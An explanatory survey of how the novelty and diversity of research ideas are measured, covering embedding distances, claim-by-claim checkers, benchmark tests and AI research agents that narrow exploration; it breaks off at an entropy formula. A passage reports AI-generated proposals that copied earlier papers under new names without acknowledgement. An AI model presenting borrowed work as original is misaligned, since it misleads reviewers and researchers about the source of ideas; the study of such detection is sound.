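# Measures of novelty and diversity in research ideas, and how far they can be trusted

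## What novelty, diversity and narrowing mean

Measures of novelty and diversity are scores for how new a research idea is, or how varied a body of research is. Many of them come from metascience, the study of research itself. Funders hope to use them to spot unusual work early, and people who build AI systems that generate research ideas need a way to check that the systems are not rehashing old papers. Many measures exist, but good evidence that they work is scarcer. Shibayama, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *State of the Art of Novelty Indicators* that researchers keep releasing new indicators although their validity "has been elusive", and that researchers choose what to count largely by convenience.

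Narrowing also matters for alignment research, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, because AI agents (programs in which a language model plans, runs code and reacts to the results) now propose and test alignment methods with little human direction. A laboratory can start many agents at once, but they are often copies of one model trained on the same text, so they may keep proposing the same few things. Nine parallel agents did this in Wen, Qiu and colleagues' *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* when they were given no separate directions. An approach that none of the copies tends to propose could then go untried, and a person reading the proposals one at a time would have no way to notice.

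### One idea and a set of ideas

Novelty is how far an idea differs from a stated body of earlier work, called the reference pool. Without a reference pool, the word has no definite meaning. *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics* (Liu and Zhai, 2026) starts from the principle that a paper is novel only relative to prior work. For example, a technique that every statistician knows can be new relative to a pool of chatbot papers, then stop being new when next year's papers that use it are added to the pool.

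*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026), a benchmark for judging research ideas, counts an idea as novel if it introduces an element nobody has used before, combines familiar elements in an untried way, or uses a familiar element in a new setting. A score that looks only for new words will miss most ideas of the last two kinds.

Diversity is how much the ideas in a set differ from one another, regardless of how novel each one is. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) describes the diversity of a group as roughly the average rarity of its members, and argues that the concept makes sense only once someone has specified which differences count. For example, a language model can use a wide vocabulary and still convey much the same meaning every time.

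A set of ideas can be novel without being diverse. Suppose ten teams each propose a way to stop a chatbot from flattering its users. The reference pool holds 500 earlier papers on retraining the chatbot, rewording its instructions or filtering its answers. None of them deals with the model's internal activity. All ten teams propose to find the internal pattern that accompanies flattery and suppress it. The proposals differ only in details, such as whether the suppression happens early or late in the computation, or only when the user has stated an opinion. Each proposal is new relative to the pool, but the set has little diversity because it contains hardly more than one idea.

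If ten other teams each reuse an established technique from a different area covered by those 500 papers, none of their proposals is new, but the set is varied. The first set scores higher than this one on average novelty but lower on diversity.

Some evidence suggests that ideas can be novel individually but similar as a group. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025) reports that models may produce unusual ideas that all belong to one domain. In a creative-writing experiment by Doshi and Hauser, access to generative AI raised the creativity ratings of individual stories but made the stories more alike. *Diversifying Personalized Research Ideation against AI-Induced Homogenization* (2026) cites that experiment as a precedent for research. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested ways to get language models out of habitual answers. Its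 prompts made individual ideas rarer, but the ideas from all the models together remained similar.

*IDEAFix* scores an idea's novelty by its distance from common knowledge. To measure sameness, it uses the same calculation but compares each idea with the other generated ideas. The same calculation can therefore measure novelty or diversity, depending on the comparison, which is one reason people confuse the two. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026), a study of funded education research, concludes from the earlier literature that novelty and diversity should not be combined into a single measure.

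### Embeddings and cosine similarity

Comparing thousands of ideas by reading them in pairs is impractical, so researchers usually compare their embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model assigns to a text so that similar texts get similar lists. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, suggests thinking of each idea as a point in a space with many dimensions.

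Real lists run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the method. Suppose a model gives idea A the list (4, 3), idea B the list (3, 4) and idea C the list (−3, 4). Each list is an arrow: for A, four steps to the right and three up. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. To get it, multiply the lists position by position, add the results, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

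cosine similarity of u and v = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

All three arrows have length 5. For A and B the sum is 4×3 + 3×4 = 24, and dividing by 5×5 gives a similarity of 0.96, so the two ideas are nearly the same. For A and C the sum is 4×(−3) + 3×4 = 0, so the arrows are at right angles. B and C have a similarity of 7/25 = 0.28. Cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity, so the three distances are 0.04, 1 and 0.72.

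These three distances can be used to measure either novelty or diversity. If A and B are earlier papers and C is a new idea, C's distance from the nearer paper, 0.72, is a novelty score. If all three are new ideas, their average distance from one another, 0.59, is a diversity score for the set. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) applies this average to sets of 50 generated ideas.

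Any measure of similarity between texts depends on which features it picks up, and variety in wording can hide sameness in method. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) studies AI agents that improve a program by repeatedly editing its code. It measures how much the edits differ as strings of characters, and separately sorts them by the kind of change each one attempts. It treats high variety on the first measure and low variety on the second as a warning sign that the agent is editing different lines but trying the same kind of thing. *REI* (2026) found a similar pattern in a language model that learned by trial and reward to propose research ideas. As training went on, the number of distinct families of method fell steadily and the most common family took a growing share, but the wording showed no matching collapse.

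### Narrowing and its baseline

Narrowing is a fall over time in the diversity of a field's work, judged against a stated baseline. The choice of baseline can change the conclusion. Suppose the average distance between a field's papers drops from 0.60 to 0.55 over five years, as its researchers take up AI tools. If neighbouring fields that hardly use the tools went from 0.60 to 0.56 in the same years, most of the drop probably has another cause, such as a newly fashionable vocabulary.

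*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) uses human papers as a baseline for AI ideas. Tang and Yang had AI agents generate 219,655 ideas, each from five published papers, and drew the same number of human papers from the same research areas. Diversity, measured as the average distance within each group, was 0.554 for the AI ideas and 0.599 for the human papers. They also measured how far each idea lay from the centre of its five starting papers, which amounts to novelty against a very small pool. This distance was 0.322 for the AI ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited the same starting papers. The agents scored lower on both measures, although they were told to be novel.

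Tang and Yang compared two sets of ideas and did not track a field over time, so neither figure shows narrowing in the strict sense, despite the paper's title. Their result suggests what would happen to a field if ideas like these displaced human ones, but it doesn't show how far that displacement has gone.

### Scores at publication and scores that need later citations

Some measures can be used as soon as a paper is published. Researchers can compare its text with earlier texts and with other papers from the same year, ask experts to rate it, or check its reference list for unusual combinations of sources. Much of the earlier work on novelty used reference lists, while Arts, Melluso and Veugelers (2023) look for new ideas in the text of publications.

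Citation counts take years to build up, and so does the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a work without also citing the works it built on. Anajama (2026), in *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project*, notes that recognition through citations can take decades. This delay was a motive for RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge*, a prize for tools that identify novelty at the time of publication.

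Ideas from AI agents may never be cited, since most of them will not become papers. Tang and Yang instead estimated each AI idea's impact by averaging the citation counts of the 20 nearest human papers. This score measures the impact of similar work and reveals little about the idea itself.

### Testing whether a measure works

Researchers have three main ways to test a measure. One is convergent validity, which is agreement between the measure and an independent indicator of the same quality. The novelty challenge tested this kind of agreement. According to Anajama, over 41,000 experts judged 37,480 recent papers, and thirty teams then tried to predict the judgements automatically. The winning system had a language model assess each paper's full text and references. Such agreement is only as reliable as the expert judgements, and experts disagree a good deal about novelty.

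A known-groups test checks whether a measure separates groups already known to differ. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) compares papers that experts had tagged as novel in some respect with papers without such a tag. Its text-based score was higher on average for every kind of novelty tag, and an older score based on reference lists did less well. But the groups may also differ in other ways, because experts probably tag papers that impressed them, and a paper can impress for reasons other than novelty.

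In a planted-change test, the researcher alters the data on purpose and checks that the score moves the right way. Liu and Zhai built a set of these tests. The simplest adds an exact copy of a paper to its own reference pool, which should lower the paper's novelty score. A measure based on the distance to the nearest earlier paper passed every time, while RAG-Novelty, a system in which a language model rates a paper after retrieving related ones, passed for 28% of papers. Diversity scores can be tested the same way. Adding a second copy of idea A to the three ideas above lowers the average distance from 0.59 to 0.47, as it should. Liu and Zhai call such tests necessary but not sufficient, since a measure could pass them all and still measure novelty badly.

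The first two tests can mislead if a third factor, most likely quality, affects both the measure and the benchmark. The machine-learning conference ICLR asked its reviewers to rate novelty in 2022 and 2023, and Liu and Zhai collected the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed, once for technical and once for empirical novelty. RAG-Novelty appeared to do very well on these papers. Its scores correlated with the technical ratings at 0.69, where 1 would be an identical ranking and 0 no relation, and no other system exceeded 0.18.

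But the high and low novelty groups were nearly the same as the accepted and rejected papers (a 93.5% match for technical novelty), and among accepted papers alone, the correlation with human novelty ratings was indistinguishable from zero. When Liu and Zhai swapped RAG-Novelty's retrieved summary of related work for a random other paper's, the correlation stayed at 0.68. The system was mostly reacting to the title and abstract, and good papers have good abstracts. Although it matched human novelty ratings best, it also usually failed to register a verbatim copy.

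Writing style can distort diversity scores in a similar way. Texts from one language model share habits of phrasing and layout, and an embedding may pick those up. Some of a gap like the one between 0.554 and 0.599 could come from style, even if the ideas were just as varied. A planted change could also test for this, by having one model rewrite the human papers in its own style without changing their content and measuring how far the score falls.

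### Warranted and unwarranted concentration

Even when a measure correctly shows that a field has concentrated on fewer ideas, the change may be good, because researchers drop approaches that fail. A field that never dropped them would be diverse but make little progress. Concentration is warranted when researchers converge on an approach because the evidence shows it works better than the others, and unwarranted when they converge because of shared tools or framings. For instance, everyone's AI assistant may suggest the same method first, or the standard software may make one method much easier to use than the rest.

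A diversity score does not depend on why a field narrowed. Suppose a field's papers divide evenly among three methods and, some years later, divide 80%, 10% and 10%. Shannon entropy, a standard measure of how evenly things spread over categories, falls from 1.58 bits to 0.92. The drop is the same whether the winning method beat its rivals in fair trials or was just the first in a list of suggestions.

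Telling the cases apart takes evidence about the neglected approaches, especially how they perform when properly tried. One useful sign is whether work stays concentrated on the same approach when results change. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the agents mostly converged on whatever method dominated the literature for a given problem, but on two of ten problems they switched once another method scored better. It seems that evidence could still overturn their framing.

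Settling on one approach is weak evidence that it is the best one. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent several times on the same task and found that the runs often levelled off at quite different scores, with gaps that considerable extra computing did not close. Each run had stayed in its own small region of possible solutions, and the lower-scoring runs had stopped at inferior ones. Cai and colleagues then tried periodically splitting a run into parallel branches, which kept the accumulated files but started with an empty conversation, and continuing from the best branch. The average score across 13 tasks was 66% higher than for single runs.

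Some cases stay ambiguous even with more data. In *REI*, the most common family of methods gained share faster when the model was trained against a more accurate verifier, the component that scores its ideas. This could be warranted concentration, if the more accurate verifier steered the model sooner towards what works. *REI* instead attributes it to reward advantages that keep reinforcing families that are already favoured. Deciding between the two explanations would require developing ideas from the shrinking families and seeing how well they work.

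## Distance from earlier work

The most direct way to score an idea's novelty is to measure the distance between its text and the texts of earlier papers. This requires several choices, each of which affects what the score means.

### From text to score

The first choice is which text to embed. Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling AI Scientists to Recognize Innovation*, use a paper's abstract. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* joins the title and the abstract. *MindFlow* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, scores an idea's motivation and its method separately and then averages the two. With averaging, an idea with a familiar motivation (distance 0.2) and an unusual method (0.6) gets 0.4, the same as an idea that scores 0.4 on both.

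Embedding models capture style as well as content, and the difference in style between two language models can outweigh the difference between their ideas. In *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), one language model proposes ideas and another refines them. The study does not measure the distance between the first ideas and the refinements, because the refining model differs in family and size, which typically dominates the distance. Humans wrote most of the papers in a typical reference pool, so an AI-written idea may lie far from them partly because of its style. Style alone could therefore raise a system's novelty scores while lowering its diversity scores.

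The third choice is the reference pool, the earlier work that ideas are compared with. Wang and colleagues' pool holds 25.4 million biomedical papers and 2.6 million preprints, while the study of education research compares each proposal only with those the US National Science Foundation had already funded in the same division. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* scores ideas against two pools: the eight papers the system read before writing, and related papers from a web search. A language model gave the scores, and three PhD students rated 20 of the ideas as a check. The model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.68 for the eight papers and 0.50 for the wider literature. With only 20 ideas, the gap could be due to chance, but novelty could plausibly be harder to judge against a large literature than against a short list.

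Nearest-paper scores also depend on pool size, because adding papers to a pool can lower the distance to the nearest one but never raise it. As a field accumulates papers, its scores will tend to fall even if its new ideas are as novel as before. Comparing novelty across years therefore requires pools of equal size.

### Nearest paper, nearest few and relative density

The simplest score is the distance from idea x to the closest paper r in the pool:

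nearest-paper score of x = smallest d(x, r) over all papers r in the pool

Here d is the cosine distance. One paper decides the whole score, so a common alternative averages over the k closest papers, r₁ to rₖ:

k-nearest score of x = (d(x, r₁) + d(x, r₂) + … + d(x, rₖ)) / k

If k is as large as the pool, this becomes the average distance to every earlier paper, which is the score used in *MindFlow* and the education study. It detects repetition poorly. If a pool holds 1,000 papers at an average distance of 0.60 from an idea, adding an exact copy of the idea lowers the average only to 0.5994. The average mostly measures how unusual the idea's topic is for the pool, and an idea on an unusual topic can still be a copy.

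A small k has a different problem when the ideas come from several fields. Papers in some fields lie closer together than papers in others, perhaps because those fields have a standard vocabulary. A distance of 0.25 could therefore mean that an idea is isolated in a crowded field, but be ordinary in a sparse one.

Wang and colleagues designed relative neighbour density to deal with this. For any text, they first compute the average distance to its Q nearest papers, which they call its neighbour density (ND), although a higher value means sparser surroundings. They do this for the idea and for each of its P nearest papers, and then report how the idea ranks among them:

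ND(x) = (d(x, r₁) + … + d(x, r_Q)) / Q

score of x = 100 × (number of x's P nearest papers r with ND(r) ≤ ND(x)) / P

The settings are P = 100 and Q = 50, so an idea is compared with its 100 nearest papers, based on the average distance from each to its own 50 nearest papers. Suppose the idea's average distance is 0.25. If 90 of the 100 papers have an average of 0.25 or less, the idea scores 90. In a sparser field, where only 30 of them do, an idea with the same average distance scores 30.

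Because the score is a rank, it can't show that a field as a whole has become more crowded. If the distances between all the papers and ideas in a field shrank by the same proportion, the rankings and scores would not change. The score can still help to pick out unusual ideas within a field.

### A test without expert labels

To test their score without paying experts, Wang and colleagues used the publication record to label papers as novel or non-novel. In computer science, the novel papers were 80 that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had selected for special presentation in 2024 and whose novelty the programme chairs had mentioned in their comments. The non-novel papers were the 99 most cited NeurIPS papers of 2015 to 2020. In biomedicine, the novel papers were 66 recent articles in the journal *Nature Medicine*, and the non-novel papers were its 99 most cited articles of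 the previous 15 years.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen novel paper scores higher than a randomly chosen non-novel one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Relative neighbour density scored 0.820 in computer science and 0.765 in biomedicine. The average distance to the five nearest papers scored slightly higher in computer science (0.856) but lower in biomedicine (0.699).

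On a mixed set of novel medical articles and non-novel computer-science papers, relative density reached 0.795, while the plain average fell to 0.362. That is worse than guessing, so the plain average tended to rank non-novel computer-science papers above novel medical ones, presumably because medical abstracts lie closer together. The comparison with neighbours therefore helps when ranking ideas from several fields at once.

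The labels assume that a recent paper in a top venue is novel and that a famous older paper no longer is, because others have built on it since. *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models, therefore counts as non-novel. That is defensible if the question is whether its idea would be new today. But every novel paper dates from 2024 or later and every non-novel paper from 2023 or earlier, so using the publication year as the novelty score would give a perfect AUROC on all three sets.

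Someone screening this year's ideas has to separate the novel ones from those that repeat earlier work, and all of them have the same date. Wang and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that recently rejected or incremental papers would have made a harder and more realistic test.

### Planted changes to the reference pool

Liu and Zhai's benchmark needs no labels because it tests novelty measures by deliberately changing the reference pool. The changes follow three axioms. Under the redundancy axiom, a paper's novelty score should fall as the pool covers more of its content. Under the relevance axiom, the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper. Under the temporality axiom, it should fall as the pool's time window moves later, since later literature has had longer to reach the same ideas.

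Liu and Zhai sampled 100 papers from each of ten research tasks in language processing, computer vision and biomedical AI, such as code generation, optical flow estimation and drug discovery. Each paper's pool consisted of the works it cites and earlier papers on the same task, which came from collections of about 1,200 to 1,900 papers.

They tested ten systems. Four use embeddings: the nearest-paper score, relative neighbour density, SemNovel (which flattens embeddings into a two-dimensional map and measures distances there) and a method that uses only titles. NovAScore, which Ai, Gong and colleagues (2024) developed for news articles, compares a text claim by claim. RAG-Novelty has a language model rate the paper. The AI Scientist, an automated research system, has a built-in novelty check in which a language model searches the literature and gives a verdict. AutoResearchClaw, another such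 system, uses a filter based on shared keywords. The last two, a tournament between pairs of ideas and a claim checker called OpenNovelty, produce no score, so they were given adapted versions of the redundancy tests.

The table covers six of the tests and gives the share of papers whose score moved in the right direction in each. An unchanged score counts as a failure, and random scores would pass about half the time. The AI Scientist's figures come from only three of the ten tasks, because running it was expensive.

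| Change to the pool, and the expected movement | Nearest paper | Relative density | NovAScore | AI Scientist check | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy (fall) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Add a reworded copy (fall) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| Spread a quarter of the paper's claims over the pool (fall) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Swap in a pool from a distant field (rise) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.29 |
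| Remove the works the paper cites (rise) | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.38 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones (fall) | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

Embedding distances detect copies almost perfectly, even reworded ones. The reworded copies had an average cosine similarity of about 0.90 to the originals, a distance of about 0.10, while the nearest ordinary paper was 0.23 away on average. The copy therefore became the nearest neighbour and lowered the novelty score.

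The scores detect overlap less well when it is spread across several papers. A language model split each paper into about seven claims and reworded them, and Liu and Zhai added each planted claim to the abstract of a different paper in the pool. With a quarter of the claims planted, the nearest-paper score fell for 66% of papers and relative density fell for 53%. Nearly all the other scores were unchanged, though relative density occasionally rose.

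Planting every one of a paper's claims in the pool lowered the average nearest-paper score only from 0.230 to 0.206, or about a tenth. Putting all the claims in one abstract lowered it to 0.187. The score depends mainly on whether a single document resembles the paper, and much less on whether the literature covers it piece by piece.

Both embedding scores rise reliably when the pool comes from another field, but they respond less reliably to smaller changes in the pool's relevance. Removing the works that a paper cites raised the nearest-paper score for only 59% of papers, because the removal changes the score only if the closest paper was one of them. Relative density is a rank with a maximum of 100, and ideas often scored 100 against both a neighbouring field and a distant one, which left the two tied.

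SemNovel and the title-only method did badly on several of these tests, partly because Liu and Zhai ran the methods on much smaller pools than their designers intended. SemNovel also redraws its map every time the pool changes. With one fixed map, its pass rate on the distant-field test rose from 0–40%, depending on the task, to at least 99%.

Overall, the eight systems that produce scores did worse on time than on redundancy or relevance. When Liu and Zhai split each pool by date into four windows of equal size, the nearest-paper score was higher against the oldest window than against the next for 73% of papers, and the margin shrank towards the present. They then compared the newest earlier window with an equal number of papers published after the one under test. The score should be lower against the later papers, because other researchers might by then have taken up or reinvented the tested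 paper's contribution. No system lowered it reliably, and every system stayed close to chance or below it even for the roughly 22% of papers that were cited by work in the later window.

Liu and Zhai's explanation is that vocabulary drifts over time, so a text lies further from both older and newer papers. On average the nearest-paper score was 0.259 against the later papers and 0.252 against the newest earlier ones. This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that famous old papers scored low against a pool that included their successors, but those were the most cited papers of several years and had many imitators. In the first eight months or so after an ordinary paper, probably too few similar papers appear to outweigh the drift in wording.

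### When the anticipating paper is the eighth neighbour

Because planted claims are artificial, Liu and Zhai also searched the reviews of 8,294 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023 for real cases in which a reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. They found 197 pairs of a submission and an earlier work that was already in the benchmark's collections. For each pair, they checked whether adding the earlier work to the pool lowered the submission's score.

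The nearest-paper score fell in 25% of the pairs and didn't change in the rest. Relative density did a little better, at 34%. NovAScore fell in 47 pairs (24%) but rose in another 47, so it did no better than noise. The named work had a median rank of eighth among the paper's neighbours, so the embeddings placed it nearby, but the nearest-paper score depends only on the closest neighbour.

Suppose a team proposes to detect flattery in chatbots by asking each question twice, once as a user who holds one opinion and once as a user who holds the opposite, and comparing the answers. The seven nearest earlier papers are all about chatbot flattery, at distances of 0.20, 0.22, 0.23, 0.25, 0.26, 0.27 and 0.28, and none uses paired questions. The eighth, at 0.29, is about bias in automated survey interviews. It uses the same method, but its abstract is full of survey terms. The next three papers are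 at 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32.

Adding the survey paper to the pool leaves the nearest-paper score at 0.20 but lowers the average over the ten nearest papers from 0.264 to 0.261. This drop is in the right direction, and the benchmark would count it as a pass.

Any other paper at a distance of 0.29 would produce the same fall of 0.003, including one about chatbot flattery that has nothing to do with paired questions. Liu and Zhai estimate that averaging over about 20 neighbours would register the named work in more than half of the 197 pairs. That would be an improvement, but the average still wouldn't show whether any neighbour had anticipated the idea, or which one. The list of the 20 nearest papers is probably more useful than the score, because a reader can check those papers for the idea.

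Some evaluations of AI-generated ideas rely heavily on such distances. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated ideas, bases 70% of its novelty score on similarity to retrieved papers and 30% on a language model's estimate. It gives similarity more weight on the grounds that the calculation is objective. The calculation is objective in that everyone who runs it gets the same answer, but it can still miss an earlier paper that describes the same method in different vocabulary.

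### Checking claim by claim

A way around the single-document problem is to break the idea into claims and look for each one separately. NovAScore does this in four steps. A language model splits the text into short self-contained statements. The system then searches a store of statements from earlier documents for up to five similar ones, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. In the version that performed best, a language model next decides whether those earlier statements entail the new one, meaning that a reader who accepted them would conclude that it is probably true. If they do, the statement isn't new. Finally, the system adds up the new statements, giving full weight to those that also appear in a summary of the document and less to the rest:

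score = (number of new main statements + w × number of new minor statements) / number of all statements

The weight w depends on the share of statements that are main ones. With Ai and colleagues' settings, it is about 0.70 when that share is 40%. A document with four main statements, one of them new, and six minor statements, three of them new, would then score (1 + 3 × 0.70) / 10 = 0.31. A reader can also see which four statements are new, which an embedding distance does not show.

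Ai and colleagues tested NovAScore on news. Its scores had a correlation of 0.626 with human labels of "new" or "not new" on one set of 500 articles, and 0.476 on a second set of 500. In a collection of 32 articles, its classifications of individual statements matched those of two annotators 94% of the time.

NovAScore did much worse on research papers, where Liu and Zhai found that it missed 27% of exact copies. Their version ran on a small, cheap language model, which may explain some of the difference. Its average score did fall about as much when the planted claims were scattered over many papers as when they were all in one, which is the advantage it was designed to have.

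That evenness has a drawback, because assembling known pieces into something that works can be a contribution. A score based only on individual claims would count such work as old, since each piece appears in some earlier paper.

OpenNovelty, which Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built to help peer reviewers, compares a paper's claims with the full text of other papers. A language model extracts the paper's main task and up to three claimed contributions, then writes 6 to 12 search queries. The search returns hundreds or thousands of papers, and filters cut them to 60 to 80. In one example, 2,328 results became 73.

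The model then reads the full text of the papers retrieved for the contributions, one at a time, and decides whether each paper refutes a claim to novelty, does not refute it, or is unclear. To call a claim refuted, it must quote a matching passage from each of the two papers. A separate program checks that the quotations occur in the texts and changes the verdict to "cannot refute" if they don't.

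Liu and Zhai ran OpenNovelty on an adapted version of their test, using 50 papers from each of two tasks. It identified the planted paper in every case of exact copying, at least 96% of cases of rewording, and 76% to 78% of cases where the claims were scattered. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. Its results on scattered claims are by far the best, but it used about half a million tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per paper.

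But the pools were small and closed, and the planted paper was certain to be in them. In real use, the search engine has to find the earlier paper first. Zhang and colleagues warn that "cannot refute" means only that the system found no conflicting work in its index, and that authors could avoid detection by writing vaguely. The system can't read figures and handles equations poorly, so it may miss a contribution that is mainly mathematical. The rule about quotations reduces false accusations but makes the system miss more repeats. Zhang and colleagues chose that trade-off because a false accusation harms an author more than a missed repeat does.

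Shahid, Radensky and colleagues (2025), in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas*, also report that finding the right papers was a main difficulty. Two of them judged the novelty of 51 ideas against the most relevant papers they could retrieve. They agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.64 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is complete agreement). The retrieved papers were often not enough, and the two sometimes relied on their own knowledge of the field.

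In a second round they used only the papers provided and a stricter definition, under which an idea is novel if its purpose, mechanism or evaluation differs from that of every retrieved paper, or if it combines these in a new way or applies them to a new area. Agreement rose slightly, to 0.68. The definition is clear but generous, since an old method for an old purpose counts as novel if the proposed evaluation is new.

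All of these checkers rely on a language model to make the final comparison, and such judgements can be unstable. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of ideas and asked which was more novel. The human-written ideas came from ICLR 2026 submissions whose reviewers had agreed on how original they were. Telling a model that reviewers had found only one of the two ideas novel could change its verdict on more than half of the pairs and shift its accuracy by over 50 percentage points. The same change to the prompt made some models more accurate and others less.

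Supplying related papers helped little. Two purpose-built novelty evaluators, one of them from Shahid and colleagues, did worse than the cheapest plain prompt that Sternlicht and colleagues tried. OpenNovelty uses narrower questions and requires quotations, so its verdicts may be more consistent. Zhang and colleagues list comparing those verdicts with expert judgement as future work.

### Undeclared copying

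Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked how often AI-written research documents repeat earlier papers without acknowledging them. Earlier studies had asked experts to rate the novelty of AI ideas, and in the most careful of these, by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. Gupta and Pruthi instead told 13 experts in language processing to assume the documents were plagiarised and look for the sources.

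The experts examined 50 documents. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of them, all new proposals, using Si and colleagues' code and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. These proposals covered 12 topics matched to the experts' specialties. The other 14 documents were four proposals from Si and colleagues and ten papers by the AI Scientist, all showcased in earlier work.

The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5 (its method matches one or two earlier papers point for point). A score of 4 meant that a large part of the method came from two or three earlier papers. Gupta and Pruthi counted 4 and 5 as plagiarism and emailed the source papers' authors to ask whether they agreed. The authors confirmed plagiarism in 12 of the 50 documents (24%), including five of the 14 showcase documents. The total rises to 18 (36%) if it includes cases where the authors could not be reached.

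One of those was a proposal called "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a method for estimating how sure a language model is of its answers. It follows a 2023 paper step by step under new names. For instance, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" (a table of how similar the model's answers are) becomes a "resonance graph". Si and colleagues' reviewers, who were judging novelty and feasibility, hadn't noticed the similarity.

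Telling experts to expect plagiarism may have made them see too much of it. In four cases the source authors lowered a score by two points or more, though the confirmed figures already include those corrections. On the other hand, the experts had limited time and surely missed some sources. More importantly, nobody searched human-written proposals with the same suspicion, so the study can't show whether 24% is high for research proposals in general. The rate may also differ for current models.

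AI systems can draw on papers they haven't memorised, because many of them read papers just before proposing an idea. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* measured this dependence by removing one of the eight supplied papers at a time and recording how much the model's word-by-word predictions for the finished idea changed. For 79.3% of ideas, one or two papers had the strongest influence on all four parts: motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan. For 39.5%, it was a single paper. Influence isn't copying, and part of it came from the order of the list, since the paper shown first had an outsized effect even after shuffling. Still, an idea that draws so heavily on one supplied paper would be easy to check against it, whereas borrowing from training data leaves no list of sources to check.

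Gupta and Pruthi also tested automatic detectors on disguised versions of 480 published papers, written by GPT-4o. A language model given both the disguised version and the original detected the copying about 89% of the time. Without access to the original, GPT-4o detected it 32.7% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.3%.

Idea-generating systems commonly search an academic database for similar papers and have a language model compare them. In a test where every proposal was a copy, this method found 68.5% of the copies with GPT-4o and 51.3% with Claude. OpenScholar, an academic search tool with 45 million papers, and the commercial plagiarism checker Turnitin found none in a sample of 36. Because the test included no original proposals, these figures don't measure false alarms, and a detector that flagged every proposal would have scored 100%.

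The drop from 89% to between 51% and 69% means that finding the source is harder than recognising it. OpenNovelty has the same weakness, as do the distance scores in another form, since they can only account for papers in the pool. Gupta and Pruthi's test was also easier than real cases, because each proposal deliberately copied one paper. In Si and colleagues' system, the search-and-compare check discarded about 1% of proposals, and every document that the experts scored 5 had passed a similar check.

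PAN, a series of competitions in text analysis, has since returned to the search problem. PAN's 2025 plagiarism task inserted copied paragraphs into otherwise genuine papers, which, according to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), was unlike the way people would plagiarise with a language model. The 2026 task requires systems to retrieve the sources themselves, including when one paragraph merges several sources or one source is spread over several paragraphs.

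## Spread and duplication within a set of ideas

Fifty ideas can copy nothing from earlier papers and still be a few ideas repeated many times. To detect this, researchers mostly use four measures: the average distance between pairs of ideas, the entropy of the categories the ideas fall into, the Vendi score and the duplicate rate. These can give conflicting results for the same set because each rests on a different choice of what counts as a repeat.

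### Average distance between pairs

For a set of n ideas x₁ to xₙ, which form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, the average is

mean pairwise distance = (sum of d(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs) / (n(n − 1)/2)

where d is the cosine distance. Shahhosseini and colleagues describe this as a common way to score sets of generated ideas, and Tang and Yang's figures of 0.554 and 0.599 are averages of this kind. The measure needs no categories and no threshold.

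Very different sets of ideas can have the same average pairwise distance. Suppose two teams submit an identical proposal for stopping chatbots from flattering users, and two other teams submit an identical proposal for keeping private data out of chatbots' answers. If the two proposals are unrelated, two of the six pairs have a distance of 0 and the other four have a distance of 1, so the average is 4/6 = 0.667. If all four teams instead study flattery with different methods and evaluations, and every pair has a similarity of 1/3, then every distance is 0.667 and the average is the same. The first set contains two distinct ideas, while the second contains four related ones.

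The average also becomes less informative as variety grows. Friedman and Dieng (2022) illustrate this in *The Vendi Score* with sets of equal clusters, where items in the same cluster are identical and items in different clusters are unrelated. In a large set, two clusters give an average distance of about 0.5, four give 0.75 and eight give 0.875. Each doubling of the number of distinct ideas raises the average by half as much as the previous one.

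Studies of whole fields sometimes use a radius instead, which measures how far papers lie from the centre of their field. Like the average, it doesn't show how many separate ideas there are.

### Entropy over categories

Shannon entropy applies once someone has sorted the ideas into categories. With pₖ as the share of ideas in category k,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

effective number of categories = 2^H

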